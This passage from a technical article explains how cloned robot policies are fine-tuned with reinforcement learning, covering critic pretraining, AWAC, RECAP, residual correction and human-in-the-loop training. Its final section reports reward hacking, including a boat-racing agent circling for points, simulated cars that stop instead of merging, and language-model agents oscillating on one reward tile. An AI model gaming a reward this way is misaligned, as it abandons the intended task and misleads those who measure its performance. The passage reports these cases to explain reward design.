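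The next batch of practice then contains fewer successes, so the critic has less to learn from. It also contains more positions that no demonstrator visited, where the policy has nothing to imitate.

Training a critic in advance on the old data doesn't necessarily solve this. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024) studied policies and critics that had both been trained with offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed log of past attempts without making new ones. Offline methods often deliberately give low values to actions missing from the log, so that the policy doesn't risk taking them, but this causes problems once the robot starts to practise.

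Suppose the critic correctly values an action at 0.9, but this time the gripper drifts slightly and reaches a position that isn't in the log. The critic's cautious estimate there is 0.1. Under the recursive rule for Q-values, the action's new target is 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.1, even if the robot would have recovered and seated the plug. The low value then spreads back one step at a time, which Zhou and colleagues call a downward spiral. The policy changes before the estimates recover.

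Overestimating an action's value is harmful too. In a blog post also called *AWAC*, Nair and Gupta (2020) describe how a policy comes to favor actions that the critic overrates, and how the inflated values then enter the critic's training targets.

On a simulated kitchen task, Zhou and colleagues discarded the old data when fine-tuning began and continued with the same offline algorithms. Two standard algorithms, CQL and IQL, fell to nearly 0% success and never recovered. Cal-QL, which was designed for later fine-tuning, fell and then recovered, but struggled to exceed its starting level. The less old data each training batch contained, the worse Cal-QL did. Its errors on the old data grew, while its errors on new data stayed small. So the critic was learning about the robot's current behaviour but becoming less accurate about the rest of the task.

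Nair and colleagues saw a similar drop after plain cloning. They used soft actor-critic, a standard off-policy algorithm, pretrained its policy by cloning, and gave it data from 15 demonstrations and 100 weaker attempts at the running task. Performance still fell at first, and the algorithm then learned about as slowly as it did from scratch.

### Staying close to actions in the data

Nair and colleagues' remedy, from 2020, was to let the critic choose among recorded actions but not send the policy towards untested ones. Their advantage-weighted actor-critic (AWAC) updates the policy by

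$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim B}\left[\ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\lambda}\right)\right]$$

B is the buffer, which holds the demonstrations and everything the robot has tried since. This is behaviour cloning with unequal weights. With λ = 1, an action with an advantage of +1 gets a weight of 2.7, an average action gets 1, and one with an advantage of −1 gets 0.37. With λ = 0.3, the weights are 28, 1 and 0.04, so the worst actions have almost no effect on the policy.

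If the critic has learned nothing and rates every action the same, all the weights are equal and the update is plain cloning of the buffer. A wrong critic can still make the policy worse, but it can only promote actions already in the buffer. Discovery is also slower, because a better action has to be tried before the update can favour it. Nair and colleagues also found it hard to choose how tight the limit should be.

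AWAC was tested on three of Rajeswaran and colleagues' tasks with the strict reward, starting from the 25 demonstrations plus 500 runs of a cloned policy. It learned the pen task in the equivalent of 20 minutes of practice and improved much faster than the demonstration-augmented policy gradient. On real robots, it learned to turn a valve, open a drawer and reposition an object, starting from 10 to 19 demonstrations per task and between 50 and 500 runs of a cloned policy. Soft actor-critic, starting from the same data, improved slowly or not at all.

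The paper describes the valve and drawer rewards as −1 for success and 0 otherwise. As written, that reward would teach the robot to keep the drawer shut. The robot learned to open it, so the sign is presumably wrong only in the text, but reviewing a reward function by hand is meant to catch this kind of error.

### Giving the critic practice data first

More recent remedies leave the policy freer and repair the critic. Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, did this for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used on-policy algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. After cloning, they run the policy without changing it, record these rollouts, and fit the critic to the returns:

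$$\phi^{*} = \arg\min_{\phi} \sum_{t} \left(v_\phi(s_t) - G_t\right)^2$$

Here φ stands for the critic's weights, v_φ(s_t) is its prediction, and G_t is the discounted reward that the policy collected from step t onwards. The critic is fitted to the policy's own returns rather than the demonstrator's because it has to predict what the clone will achieve. If the demonstrator always seats the plug and the clone does so half the time, a critic fitted to the demonstrations would predict returns that are too high, and the clone's ordinary actions would all look worse than expected.

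They also run the rollouts past the point where the simulator would normally stop the episode. Otherwise, the critic would learn that a robot walking well just before the cut-off has almost no reward left to earn. They freeze much of the policy network during fine-tuning so that PPO can adjust the final decision without erasing the features learned from the demonstrations.

The researchers tested 15 simulated tasks. The demonstrators were trained agents, not people, and the researchers deliberately stopped training them at 65% of the target return. Five of the results are below, in thousands of steps needed to reach the target, including demonstrations and rollouts.

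| Task | No pretraining | Policy only | Policy and critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | not reached | 190.6 | 56.1 |
| One-legged hopper | 588 | 87 | 30.9 |
| Four-legged walker | 544 | 191 | 98.7 |
| Arm pushing an object | not reached | 175 | 111 |
| Humanoid | not reached | 52.1 | 53.1 |

For the two-legged walker, 49,500 of the 56,100 steps were rollouts for pretraining the critic. Fine-tuning then took 6,000 steps, compared with 190,000 when the critic started untrained. When only the policy was pretrained, both the two-legged and four-legged walkers fell below the demonstrator's level early in training. Pretraining the critic as well reduced this drop on some tasks but not all.

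Pretraining the critic as well as the policy saved an average of 30.9% of the steps across the 15 tasks. The paper's more prominent figure, a saving of 86.1% over no pretraining, covers only the six tasks on which plain PPO reached the target. On three tasks, critic pretraining made training slightly slower, by up to 9.2%, and the researchers don't know why. They also tuned settings, including the amount of rollout data, separately for each task, and an engineer with one robot would have to do the same tuning.

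Ramrakhya and colleagues had used a simpler version of the same idea for navigation. They froze the cloned policy at the start of reinforcement learning, trained only the critic until it stabilized, and then unfroze the policy. Kernbach and colleagues tried this on their own 15 tasks, and it needed more steps than their method on 13 of them.

Zhou and colleagues address the downward spiral with a warm-up, in which the pretrained policy runs unchanged for 5,000 steps to fill an empty buffer. They then discard the old data and train both the policy and the critic on the new data, using an ordinary off-policy algorithm without the built-in caution. Performance still dips but recovers quickly. Without the warm-up, results on three simulated tasks were worse or much more erratic. Filling the buffer with the same number of steps from the old data also worked less well, which suggests that the critic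 needs examples of what the current policy does, not just more examples.

On a real arm that had to fit a block with pegs into a frame, success rose from 13 of 20 attempts to 20 of 20 in 18 minutes, including 11 minutes of warm-up. SERL had the same earlier data but scored 0 of 20 after 50 minutes, often stalling in unfamiliar positions. It also failed Liu and colleagues' plug test. Both tests come from researchers proposing an alternative to SERL, though their results agree. In the block test, the earlier data came from a previous reinforcement-learning run, not from teleoperation, and the policy started with a pretrained critic. The result therefore supports warming up, but it doesn't show how well the method would work from a purely cloned start.

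### Does the critic need pretraining at all?

Dong, Polonsky and colleagues tested critic pretraining directly in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (July 2026). They cloned one policy for each of six simulated robot-arm tasks, using 10 to 100 demonstrations per task. They then compared fine-tuning the same policy with a critic pretrained on the demonstration data and with a critic that started from random weights. Pretraining made little or no difference to the success rate, and on several tasks it made learning worse. It sometimes gave an early advantage, but this disappeared as training went on.

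Their explanation is that the pretrained critic estimates how well things will go if the clone keeps acting, whereas fine-tuning needs an estimate of how well they would go under a better policy. If the clone usually jams the plug at a particular angle, its critic will give that angle a low value, even though the angle should have a high value under a policy that has learned to wiggle the plug free.

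To check this, the researchers trained clones until they succeeded almost every time, pretrained a critic on each, and compared its preferences between actions with those of critics from fully trained agents. The preferences were close but not the same. The researchers tried three ways of pushing the pretrained critic towards better actions without new practice, but none closed the gap.

A single policy also produces a narrow range of actions. If the robot nearly always does the same thing in a given position, the critic can learn how good the position is but not which action is best there. Dong and colleagues therefore trained several policies on the same demonstrations and put rollouts from all of them in the buffer before fine-tuning. On average, this performed 1.26 times as well as ordinary critic pretraining. Using more policies generally helped, even when the total number of rollouts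 stayed the same.

By contrast, richer practice data was not the reason Wagenmaker and colleagues' posterior behaviour cloning helped. The two results are compatible because Dong and colleagues' learner, unlike Wagenmaker and colleagues' frozen clone, can move towards actions that the richer data shows to be good.

The disagreement with Kernbach and colleagues is harder to settle. Part of it probably comes from the algorithms. PPO's critic is meant to estimate the current policy's return, which is exactly what rollouts of the clone measure, while an off-policy critic has to rank actions, including ones the clone rarely takes. The data also differed. Kernbach and colleagues fitted their critic to new rollouts, while Dong and colleagues pretrained theirs on the existing demonstrations. On three of the six tasks, those demonstrations were all successes, which gave the critic little basis for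 predicting which actions lead to failure.

The learner that Dong and colleagues used for their main tests may also have made an untrained critic less dangerous. It keeps a supervised copy of the cloned policy, lets a second network adjust each action only slightly, and draws half of every training batch from the original data, so a bad critic can't change the policy much. But this can't be the whole explanation, because they found no meaningful benefit with a second algorithm, RLPD, either. Zhou and colleagues' results fall in between. Starting from the pretrained policy was crucial in their tests. Starting from the pretrained critic helped on maze tasks, where the old data covered many situations, but added nothing in some other domains.

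No experiment has varied the algorithm, the data and the learner's safeguards separately, so it isn't clear which matters most. The three papers agree more about what to do in practice than their titles suggest. All three improve fine-tuning by running the starting policy for a while and training the critic on the results. For an engineer with a cloned plug policy, a few thousand steps of this take little time, and the evidence for doing so is stronger than for pretraining a critic on the demonstrations alone.

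### Large robot models

The methods so far mostly train a small network for one task. A vision-language-action model is a much larger network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. Developers train these models mainly by imitation, using demonstrations of many tasks on many robots. Like other cloned policies, they tend to be unreliable. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company that builds them, says it is relatively easy to get one to succeed at a task some of the time and quite hard to make it reliable.

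The company's researchers Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe how they improved one of these models through practice. Pretraining used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The action-generating part of the model is related to a diffusion policy, and such networks don't readily give the probability of an action, which ordinary policy gradients need. The researchers therefore turned reinforcement learning back into a kind of imitation, in a method they call RECAP:

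1. The robot attempts the task. Each attempt gets a label for success or failure, and an operator may take over to correct mistakes.
2. A separate value network learns to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. The system uses these predictions to estimate each recorded action's advantage, and labels the action positive if the advantage is above a threshold. Human corrections always count as positive.
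4. The model trains to imitate all the data, good and bad, with the label as part of its input.
5. When the robot works, it runs with the label set to positive, which asks the model for the kind of action that made better progress.

Suppose the value network predicts 300 remaining steps and, 50 steps later, predicts 230. The robot has made 70 steps of progress in 50, so the advantage is +20. If the second prediction is 290, the advantage is −40. The method is related to AWAC, but where AWAC gives bad actions a low weight, this method trains the model on them as examples of what a negative label means. Each new round of training starts from the original pretrained model, which the researchers found helped to avoid gradual drift.

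The reward is short enough to check by hand. It is −1 for every step, 0 at a successful end and a large penalty, −C, at a failed one. The size of C needs checking. The robot takes 50 steps a second, so folding a shirt in 150 seconds scores about −7,500. If C were only 1,000, a robot that failed after one second would score about −1,050, much better than one that folded the shirt. Amin and colleagues don't give a value for C, but they say they chose it large enough to give failed attempts low values.

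Amin and colleagues report that practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour on the two hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. These figures come from the developer, which also chose the tasks. The final model also learned from operators' corrections, which are in effect new demonstrations aimed at its weak points, so we can't tell from the overall gain how much the reward contributed. Other groups had already fine-tuned large robot models with PPO and similar algorithms, though Amin and colleagues say they did so on simpler tasks, such as moving a bowl or unfolding a mat.

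Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the company trained its next general model partly on recordings from RECAP training, labelled for speed and quality. The model therefore imitates behaviour that reinforcement learning discovered, and it could also learn any bad habit that a reward encouraged and the quality labels missed. In the company's own comparison on laundry, espresso and boxes, this single model matches the success rates of the specialists that RECAP produced, and sometimes works faster. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a beta service that lets customers fine-tune its latest models and run them on their own robots, which should make outside testing easier.

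Physical Intelligence has also tried practising only the hardest few seconds of a task. In its *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), the large model stays frozen while the robot practises, and passes a compressed summary of its observations to a small policy and critic. The small policy also receives the large model's proposed action and learns to edit it, with a penalty for straying too far. To learn to plug in an Ethernet cable, the robot needed 15 minutes of practice data, collected over two hours. The median attempt then took 66 time steps, compared with 228 for the original model and 146 for human teleoperation. Half of the attempts were faster than any demonstration in the data set. Because the large model is frozen, practice can't erase what it learned from the demonstrations, and the critic can do harm only through the small policy's edits.

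## Keeping the demonstrations or the cloned policy alongside a separate learner

Direct fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the demonstrator's skill, so an untrained critic can damage that skill. To prevent this, engineers can keep the demonstrations as recordings or freeze the weights of the cloned policy. They then train a second policy, the learner, with reinforcement learning. The main designs differ in which policy controls the robot.

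| Design | What the system keeps | Who chooses the action | What training changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations in the buffer | Recordings | The learner | Learner and critic |
| Guide policy | Frozen clone | The clone first, then the learner | Learner and critic |
| Residual correction | Frozen clone, often recordings too | Both, because the robot adds their actions together | Correction policy and critic |
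| Competing proposals | Frozen clone and recordings | The critic, between two proposals | Learner and critic |
| Human corrections | Recordings, including every takeover | The learner, or a person who takes over | Learner and critic |

### Demonstrations in the replay buffer

The simplest design puts the demonstrations into an off-policy learner's replay buffer before training starts and never deletes them. *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards* (Vecerik, Hester and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) used this design. Unlike behaviour cloning, it requires a reward for every recorded step. The critic can then propagate value backwards from the demonstrator's success before the robot has succeeded itself.

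The learner doesn't draw steps from the buffer evenly. It draws step *i* with a probability proportional to p_i^0.3, where

$$p_i = \delta_i^2 + \lambda_3 \left|\nabla_a Q(s_i, a_i)\right|^2 + \epsilon + \epsilon_D$$

Here δ_i is the critic's most recent error on that step, and the second term measures how strongly the step would change the policy. The constant ε gives every step some chance of being sampled, and ε_D is a bonus added only to demonstration steps. A step with 100 times the priority of another is sampled about four times as often. As the critic's errors on the demonstrations shrink, the demonstrations' share of the training data falls without anyone setting a schedule.

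Vecerik and colleagues first rewarded a simulated robot for getting closer to the goal. The robot pressed the plug against the outside of the socket, close to the goal, and never explored the opening. With demonstrations and a sparse reward, it learned all four simulated insertion tasks, usually finishing in a quarter to half as many steps as the demonstrators. Plain imitation did poorly on all four. On a simulated clip task, one demonstration was enough, and the benefit of adding more levelled off at 50 to 100.

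They then had a real arm push a flexible nylon clip into a rigid housing. A person guided a second arm by hand, so that only the forces of the task acted on the working arm. Collecting 100 demonstrations took 10 to 15 minutes of robot time. The learner with demonstrations and a sparse reward did better than the same basic algorithm with a shaped reward and no demonstrations, though they ran the experiment on the real arm only twice. The computer calculated the sparse reward from the distance between the clip's prongs and their target positions, which required knowing where the housing was.

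Later systems often use RLPD's simpler rule of drawing half of every training batch from the demonstrations and half from new practice. With 20 demonstrations of 100 steps each and 50,000 steps of practice, the demonstrations are about 4% of the data, but the learner trains on each demonstrated step 25 times as often as on each practice step.

The critic can use the buffer to learn where the rewards are, but the learner still has to get the robot there. Early in training, it may not control the robot well enough to do so.

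### A guide that hands over earlier and earlier

A frozen clone can take the robot most of the way. Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, let the clone, or guide, act for the first *h* steps of each episode and the learner for the rest:

$$\pi_t = \begin{cases} \pi^{\text{guide}} & \text{if } t \le h \\ \pi^{\text{learner}} & \text{if } t > h \end{cases}$$

With the plug, training might go like this:

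1. The guide acts for 50 steps and brings the plug to just above the socket. The learner only has to find the final push, which random movement can do fairly often.
2. When the two together succeed often enough, the engineer's threshold triggers an earlier handover, at step 40. The learner now has to reach positions from which it already knows how to finish.
3. The handover moves earlier each time they pass the threshold, until the learner does the whole task.

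This helps for the same reason that a combination lock is easier to open if you can test each digit separately. If a task has 20 steps and only one of two actions is right at each, a random attempt succeeds about once in a million. With a guide that reliably reaches the last step, the learner can try both actions there, then both at the step before, and so on, which takes about 40 attempts in all. Uchendu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. With simple exploration methods, the practice needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task, but with a suitable guide it grows only polynomially. The guide has to visit the states that the best policy would visit, but it doesn't have to choose the best actions in them. A clone that occasionally reaches each stage of the insertion could qualify, even if it usually fails.

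On two simulated grasping tasks with sparse rewards, they compared this design with putting demonstrations in the buffer. Both designs used QT-Opt as the underlying algorithm.

| Task and demonstrations | Clone alone | Demonstrations in buffer | Guide policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift any object, 20 | 19% | 0% | 91% |
| Lift any object, 2,000 | 40% | 92% | 93% |
| Lift any object, 20,000 | 92% | 93% | 95% |
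| Lift a named object, 20 | 5% | 29% | 54% |
| Lift a named object, 2,000 | 30% | 15% | 52% |
| Lift a named object, 20,000 | 48% | 27% | 55% |

The guide helped most when demonstrations were scarce. With 20,000 of them, the clone alone was nearly as good. On a simulated door task with a large data set, adding a guide even lowered the offline algorithm IQL's score, from 50 out of 100 to 29.

When Uchendu and colleagues chose the handover point at random in every episode instead of following the gradual schedule, learning was slower at first but reached about the same level. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from practising in useful positions, whatever the order.

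*Efficiently Initializing Reinforcement Learning With Prior Policies* (Uchendu and Xiao, 2022), a blog post about the method, adds that the guide can also be a hand-written program or a live person. A bad guide can make learning slower than random exploration. If it stands still, for example, the learner starts from the same position with less time left. The published experiments were all in simulation, so they don't show how well the handover works on a real robot.

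### Adding a correction to a frozen policy

In residual learning, the clone and the learner act together at every step:

$$a_t = a_t^{\text{base}} + a_t^{\text{res}}$$

The base policy outputs an action, the learner outputs a correction, and the robot carries out the sum. If the base policy moves the gripper 3 millimetres to the right and the engineer limits corrections to 1 millimetre, the gripper moves between 2 and 4 millimetres to the right. The learner can slow or speed up the movement but can't reverse it.

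Schoettler and colleagues' corrected controller and Physical Intelligence's Ethernet system both use residual learning, in which a learner corrects the actions of an existing policy. Ankile, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*, applied it to a real humanoid robot with two five-fingered hands. Their base policy used action chunking, which suits imitation but makes reinforcement learning hard. For a robot with 29 joints, one chunk contained 870 numbers, and a learner would have had to choose them all at once. The correction needs only 29 numbers at a time, and it changes at every step, so the robot can react before the chunk ends.

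Training has four parts:

1. The engineers clone a base policy and freeze it.
2. The robot runs the base policy with small random changes, to put some practice data in the buffer.
3. The learner receives the observation and the base action, and outputs a correction.
4. The critic rates the combined action, and the learner adjusts its corrections to raise that rating. Half of each training batch comes from the demonstrations.

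An operator entered the reward by hand, 1 for success and 0 otherwise. In the first real task, the robot had to pick up a small woolly ball and put it in a box. The base policy had learned from about 1,000 demonstrations with four objects, but succeeded with the ball only 14% of the time. After 134 practice attempts, or about 15 minutes of movement, the success rate was 64%. In the second task, the robot had to pass a soft package from one hand to the other. The base policy succeeded 23% of the time after about 900 demonstrations, and 343 practice attempts raised this to 64%.

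The evaluators started both policies from matching positions and didn't know which one they were watching until after each round. This makes the improvement more convincing than an ordinary before-and-after test. The robot still failed a third of the time, which is too often for factory use. In simulation, the method reached near-perfect success on all five tasks. On one of them, it needed about 200,000 steps, while an on-policy version of residual learning needed 40 million.

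Keeping the base policy frozen affects how the robot moves as well as how often it succeeds. Ankile and colleagues found that training without a base policy led to faster but more aggressive movements, unsuitable for a real robot. This is probably partly because discounting favours speed and the reward doesn't penalise rough handling. The drawback is that corrections can make the existing strategy more precise but can't replace it with a fundamentally different one.

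### Letting the critic choose between two actions

Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh (2023), in *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, also freeze the clone but don't combine its action with the learner's. At each step, both policies propose an action, and the robot carries out the one with the higher Q-value:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \,\in\, \{a^{\text{IL}},\, a^{\text{RL}}\}} Q_{\phi'}(s, a)$$

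IL stands for imitation learning and marks the clone's proposal, RL marks the learner's, and φ′ denotes a slowly changing copy of the critic's weights. The critic's training target makes the same choice at the next step:

$$Q_{\phi}(s_t, a_t) \leftarrow r_t + \gamma \max_{a' \,\in\, \{a^{\text{IL}}_{t+1},\, a^{\text{RL}}_{t+1}\}} Q_{\phi'}(s_{t+1}, a')$$

Suppose the plug is resting against the edge of the socket. The clone proposes pressing down, and the untrained learner proposes lifting the plug away. If the critic scores pressing down at 0.50 and lifting at 0.20, the robot presses down.

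The plug isn't live yet, so the reward for this step is 0. In the new position, the critic values the clone's next action at 0.60 and the learner's at 0.10. With γ = 0.99, the target for pressing is 0.99 × 0.60, or about 0.59. An ordinary learner would use only its own next action and get a target of about 0.10. It would learn a value near zero for pressing, although the clone could have completed the task.

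Later, the learner may propose a wiggle that the critic rates at 0.75. The robot then wiggles in this position and keeps using the clone's actions wherever they still score higher, so nobody has to decide when to switch from the clone to the learner.

If the critic's estimates are wrong, the robot can choose the worse action. Suppose pressing is really worth 0.55 and sliding sideways 0.30, but the critic estimates them at 0.40 and 0.60. The robot slides, and the critic is then updated using the result. If the best action after sliding has a value of 0.30, the new target for sliding is about 0.30, and repeated updates bring the estimate down from 0.60. Once it drops below 0.40, the robot presses again. By then, the robot will have failed some attempts and may have bent a pin.

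The opposite mistake, an estimate that is too low, can last longer. If wiggling is worth 0.80 but the critic gives it 0.30 and pressing 0.55, the robot presses every time. It never records what a wiggle does, so it has no direct evidence against the low estimate. Hu and colleagues point out that the best action can keep being passed over in this way, and they offer a softer rule that chooses each proposal with probability proportional to exp(βQ). At their setting of β = 10, the robot would wiggle about one time in 13. The softer rule worked better when the inputs were measured positions. They found it unnecessary with camera images, possibly because each update to an image network also changes its estimates for many similar situations.

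They tested the method on a real robot arm with three tasks, giving each final policy 20 attempts. The rewards were sparse and came from hand-written rules. For the drawer task, the rule used a side camera to detect a red patch that was visible only when the drawer was open.

- The arm had to lift a foam block, starting from ten demonstrations. When the block lay at the edge of the camera's view, where no demonstration had put it, the clone never succeeded and the full system succeeded 95% of the time.
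- With 30 demonstrations of opening the drawer, the system succeeded in every test after 10,000 steps of practice. Neither of the two alternatives got beyond about 15% by then.
- Hanging a cloth on a hook was the hardest. After two hours, the system's success rate was 20 percentage points higher than the clone's, while both alternatives were still doing worse than the clone.

One alternative was RLPD, and the other was direct fine-tuning of a cloned policy with a penalty for moving away from the demonstrations. On four fairly easy simulated tasks, direct fine-tuning did about as well as the new method and was slightly ahead at first. The new method did better on harder tasks, partly because it used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the policy network during training. Adding dropout to direct fine-tuning improved it a lot, although it still came second.

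In further simulation tests, the clone helped in both of its roles, though removing it from the critic's targets did more harm than removing it from the choice of action. Keeping the policies separate also lets them use different kinds of network. A deep image network imitated well but performed poorly in reinforcement learning, and the reverse was true of a shallower one.

### A penalty that depends on the critic

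Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dexterous Hand Manipulation via Efficient Imitation-Bootstrapped Online Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar name for a different design. Their learner starts with the clone's weights and changes them, as in direct fine-tuning. A frozen copy of the clone never controls the robot and serves only for comparison. Training maximises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s,a)\right] \;-\; \alpha\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert a^{e} - \pi(s^{e})\rVert^2\right]$$

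where s^e and a^e are the demonstrator's states and actions, α is a fixed weight, and λ is the share of recent states in which the critic rates the frozen clone's action above the learner's. If the clone looks better in 80% of states, most of the weight goes to imitation. If it never looks better, the penalty disappears. (The paper's pseudocode adds the squared error where the formula subtracts it. Taken literally, that version would push the hand away from the demonstrated movements.)

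A six-jointed robot hand learned to pick up four objects, with 31 to 40 demonstrations per object and 41 to 72 minutes of training. The reward came from a classifier, a network trained to recognise success in camera images. Each success rate below comes from 40 attempts.

| Object | Clone | Fine-tuned without penalty | Fine-tuned with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 70% | 0% | 87.5% |
| Cube | 7.5% | 0% | 90% |
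| Scanner | 80% | 0% | 90% |
| Soft doll | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Without the penalty, the hand began to shake, swept the cup away and knocked the scanner over. After that, it received no rewards that could have helped it recover. SERL, which has demonstrations but no cloned policy, scored 0% on all four tasks.

The penalty doesn't prevent the initial drop. During the first 1,000 steps, λ barely changed and the success rate stayed low, because the critic didn't yet have enough practice data to rate the clone higher. The penalty then rose quickly and performance recovered. The clone was also a weak baseline. A stronger imitation method with action chunking matched the final success rate on the cube and came close on the cup without any reinforcement learning, although practice did make the cup task much faster.

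### A person who takes over during training

All of these systems collect their demonstrations before practice begins, but the robot's worst problems usually appear later, in positions that no demonstrator visited. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, keep an operator at the controls throughout training. Their system, HIL-SERL, extends SERL:

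1. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration buffer.
2. The robot practises. When it gets stuck or is about to make a serious mistake, the operator takes over with a SpaceMouse and then hands control back.
3. The operator's actions go into both the demonstration buffer and the ordinary practice buffer. The robot's own actions go only into the practice buffer.
4. Each training batch draws equally from the two buffers.
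5. The operator takes over less often as the robot improves.

Unlike older correction methods, which train the policy to copy what the person did, this method uses the corrections as data for reinforcement learning, so the policy can improve on them.

Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success, especially early in training. They found that short, specific corrections worked better. After a long, successful takeover, the data includes a success from a position where the policy alone might have failed, so the critic overestimates that position's value.

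The table shows some of their results. The clones learned from the same amount of human data as HIL-SERL.

| Task | Clone | HIL-SERL | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 29% | 100% | 1.5 hours |
| Pick up and insert a USB connector | 26% | 100% | 2.5 hours |
| Push a cable into a clip | 95% | 100% | 1.25 hours |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 2% | 100% | 6 hours |
| Whip one block out of a Jenga tower | 8% | 100% | 1.25 hours |

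HIL-SERL reached 100% success on all 12 tasks for which the researchers trained a policy, while the cloned policies averaged about 50%. It took an average of 5.4 seconds per attempt, compared with 9.6 for the cloned policies. The abstract gives training times of 1 to 2.5 hours, but the timing belt task took much longer. The movement in the Jenga task was too fast for a person to correct usefully, so the system had only 30 demonstrations and no corrections. Corrections are therefore not always necessary, although the researchers consider them crucial for the harder tasks.

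A learned classifier gives a reward of 1 when the camera images show a finished task. Grasping tasks also have a small penalty for using the gripper unnecessarily. Training the classifier takes about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which an operator can collect in roughly five minutes. It is usually more than 95% accurate, but this can still leave many false rewards. If it misclassified 1% of images as successes and the errors were independent, a failed attempt lasting 100 steps would have a 63% chance of receiving a reward. Errors on neighbouring images tend to occur together, so the real chance should be lower, but practice can lead the policy towards images that the classifier wrongly classifies as successes. Luo and colleagues collect extra examples when they find such errors.

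Later work has built on this design. *ReF-HIL* (2026) also starts from 20 demonstrations per task and adds SpaceMouse corrections during practice. According to *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026), researchers now use human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning to fine-tune vision-language-action models too.

### Compared with direct fine-tuning

Training can't erase what a frozen clone has learned, but this protects the finished robot only if it still uses the clone. Residual learning keeps the clone, as do methods in which the clone and the learner propose competing actions, so the robot always has to run both networks. Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning phases out the guide policy, after which nothing stops the learner from getting worse. Demonstrations in a buffer remain available for training, but the policy may not follow them.

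The case for a separate learner is weaker if direct fine-tuning can avoid the initial collapse. Huang and colleagues' clones collapsed when fine-tuned with an untrained critic, and Hu and colleagues describe the same weakness in the direct fine-tuning they tested. Neither group tried Zhou and colleagues' warm-up, which might have closed much of the gap between direct fine-tuning and a separate learner. The warm-up would also help a system that chooses between two proposals, since a bad critic harms both approaches.

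The number of demonstrations needed depends on what the cloned policy has to do. If it only has to bring the robot near the goal, 20 may be enough. Residual learning needs a base policy that already has the right general strategy, and Ankile and colleagues used 900 or more demonstrations to get one for their humanoid. HIL-SERL needs few recordings at the start, but someone has to watch the robot for hours and know when to step in. Engineers who have a working policy but no longer have its training data can still use the policy as a guide, but they can't use methods that draw on stored demonstrations.

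Direct fine-tuning has the fewest built-in limits on how good the policy can become, because it can change every weight. A guide or a buffer of demonstrations doesn't cap performance either, and a learner that competes with the clone can eventually have its action chosen every time. Only residual learning deliberately keeps the robot near the clone's actions. In practice, how good the policy can become often depends on details such as action chunking. On the longest simulated task in Ankile and colleagues' tests, every method without chunked actions failed, including competing proposals, while residual learning on a chunked base policy succeeded almost every time. Like most of the comparisons here, this one comes from the researchers who designed the method that did best.

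## How hand-written rewards go wrong, and the case for human review

The training methods described so far take the reward function as given. They help a robot earn more reward with less practice, but whether the robot also does the intended job depends on what the function rewards. A designer can get this wrong by leaving out an outcome that matters, by rewarding a measure that usually, but not always, tracks the goal, or by adding a reward to guide learning that ends up worth more than the reward for reaching the goal.

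### An outcome left out

The plug reward that gives 1 for a live connection has this fault, because a robot can crack the socket and still get the 1. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a less clear-cut case, in which agents were trained to set social-distancing rules in a simulated COVID epidemic. The true reward, a full statement of what the researchers wanted, balanced public health, the economy and political cost. The agents trained on proxies, or stand-ins for the true reward, one of which left out political cost.

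Agents with larger networks learned to tighten the rules earlier, before hospitals showed clear signs of infection. This kept both intensive-care use and the average strictness of the rules low. Pan and colleagues count it as a failure because strict rules without visible illness may cause unrest, but a public-health official might well call it a success. Who is right depends on how much political backlash matters, which more simulations can't settle.

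### A measure that comes apart from the goal

In the OpenAI blog post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe the best-known example, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players score by hitting targets along the route, not by finishing the course. The researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon, where it circled and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% more on average than human players.

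Clark and Amodei suggested learning from demonstrations as one remedy. Most people who play a racing game try to finish the race, so an agent that only imitates them would do the same. But if training then continues on the score, the agent can still earn more points in the lagoon than by finishing.

Language models can fail in a similar way. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes models trained on a boat race in a small grid, where tiles marked with arrows give a reward for moving in the right direction. The models moved back and forth on a single arrow tile. Models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters both earned a reward of about 22. They scored close to 0 on a hidden measure of what the designers wanted, whereas completing laps would have scored about 50.

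Pan and colleagues built a similar case with simulated cars joining a motorway. The goal was a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge while slowing the other cars slightly, and agents with larger networks learned to stop on the slip road and never merge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it joins and everyone slows to 20 metres a second, the average speed is 20. If it stops and the other ten drive at 25, the average is 22.7, so the reward is higher even though one car never arrives.

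### A hint worth more than the goal

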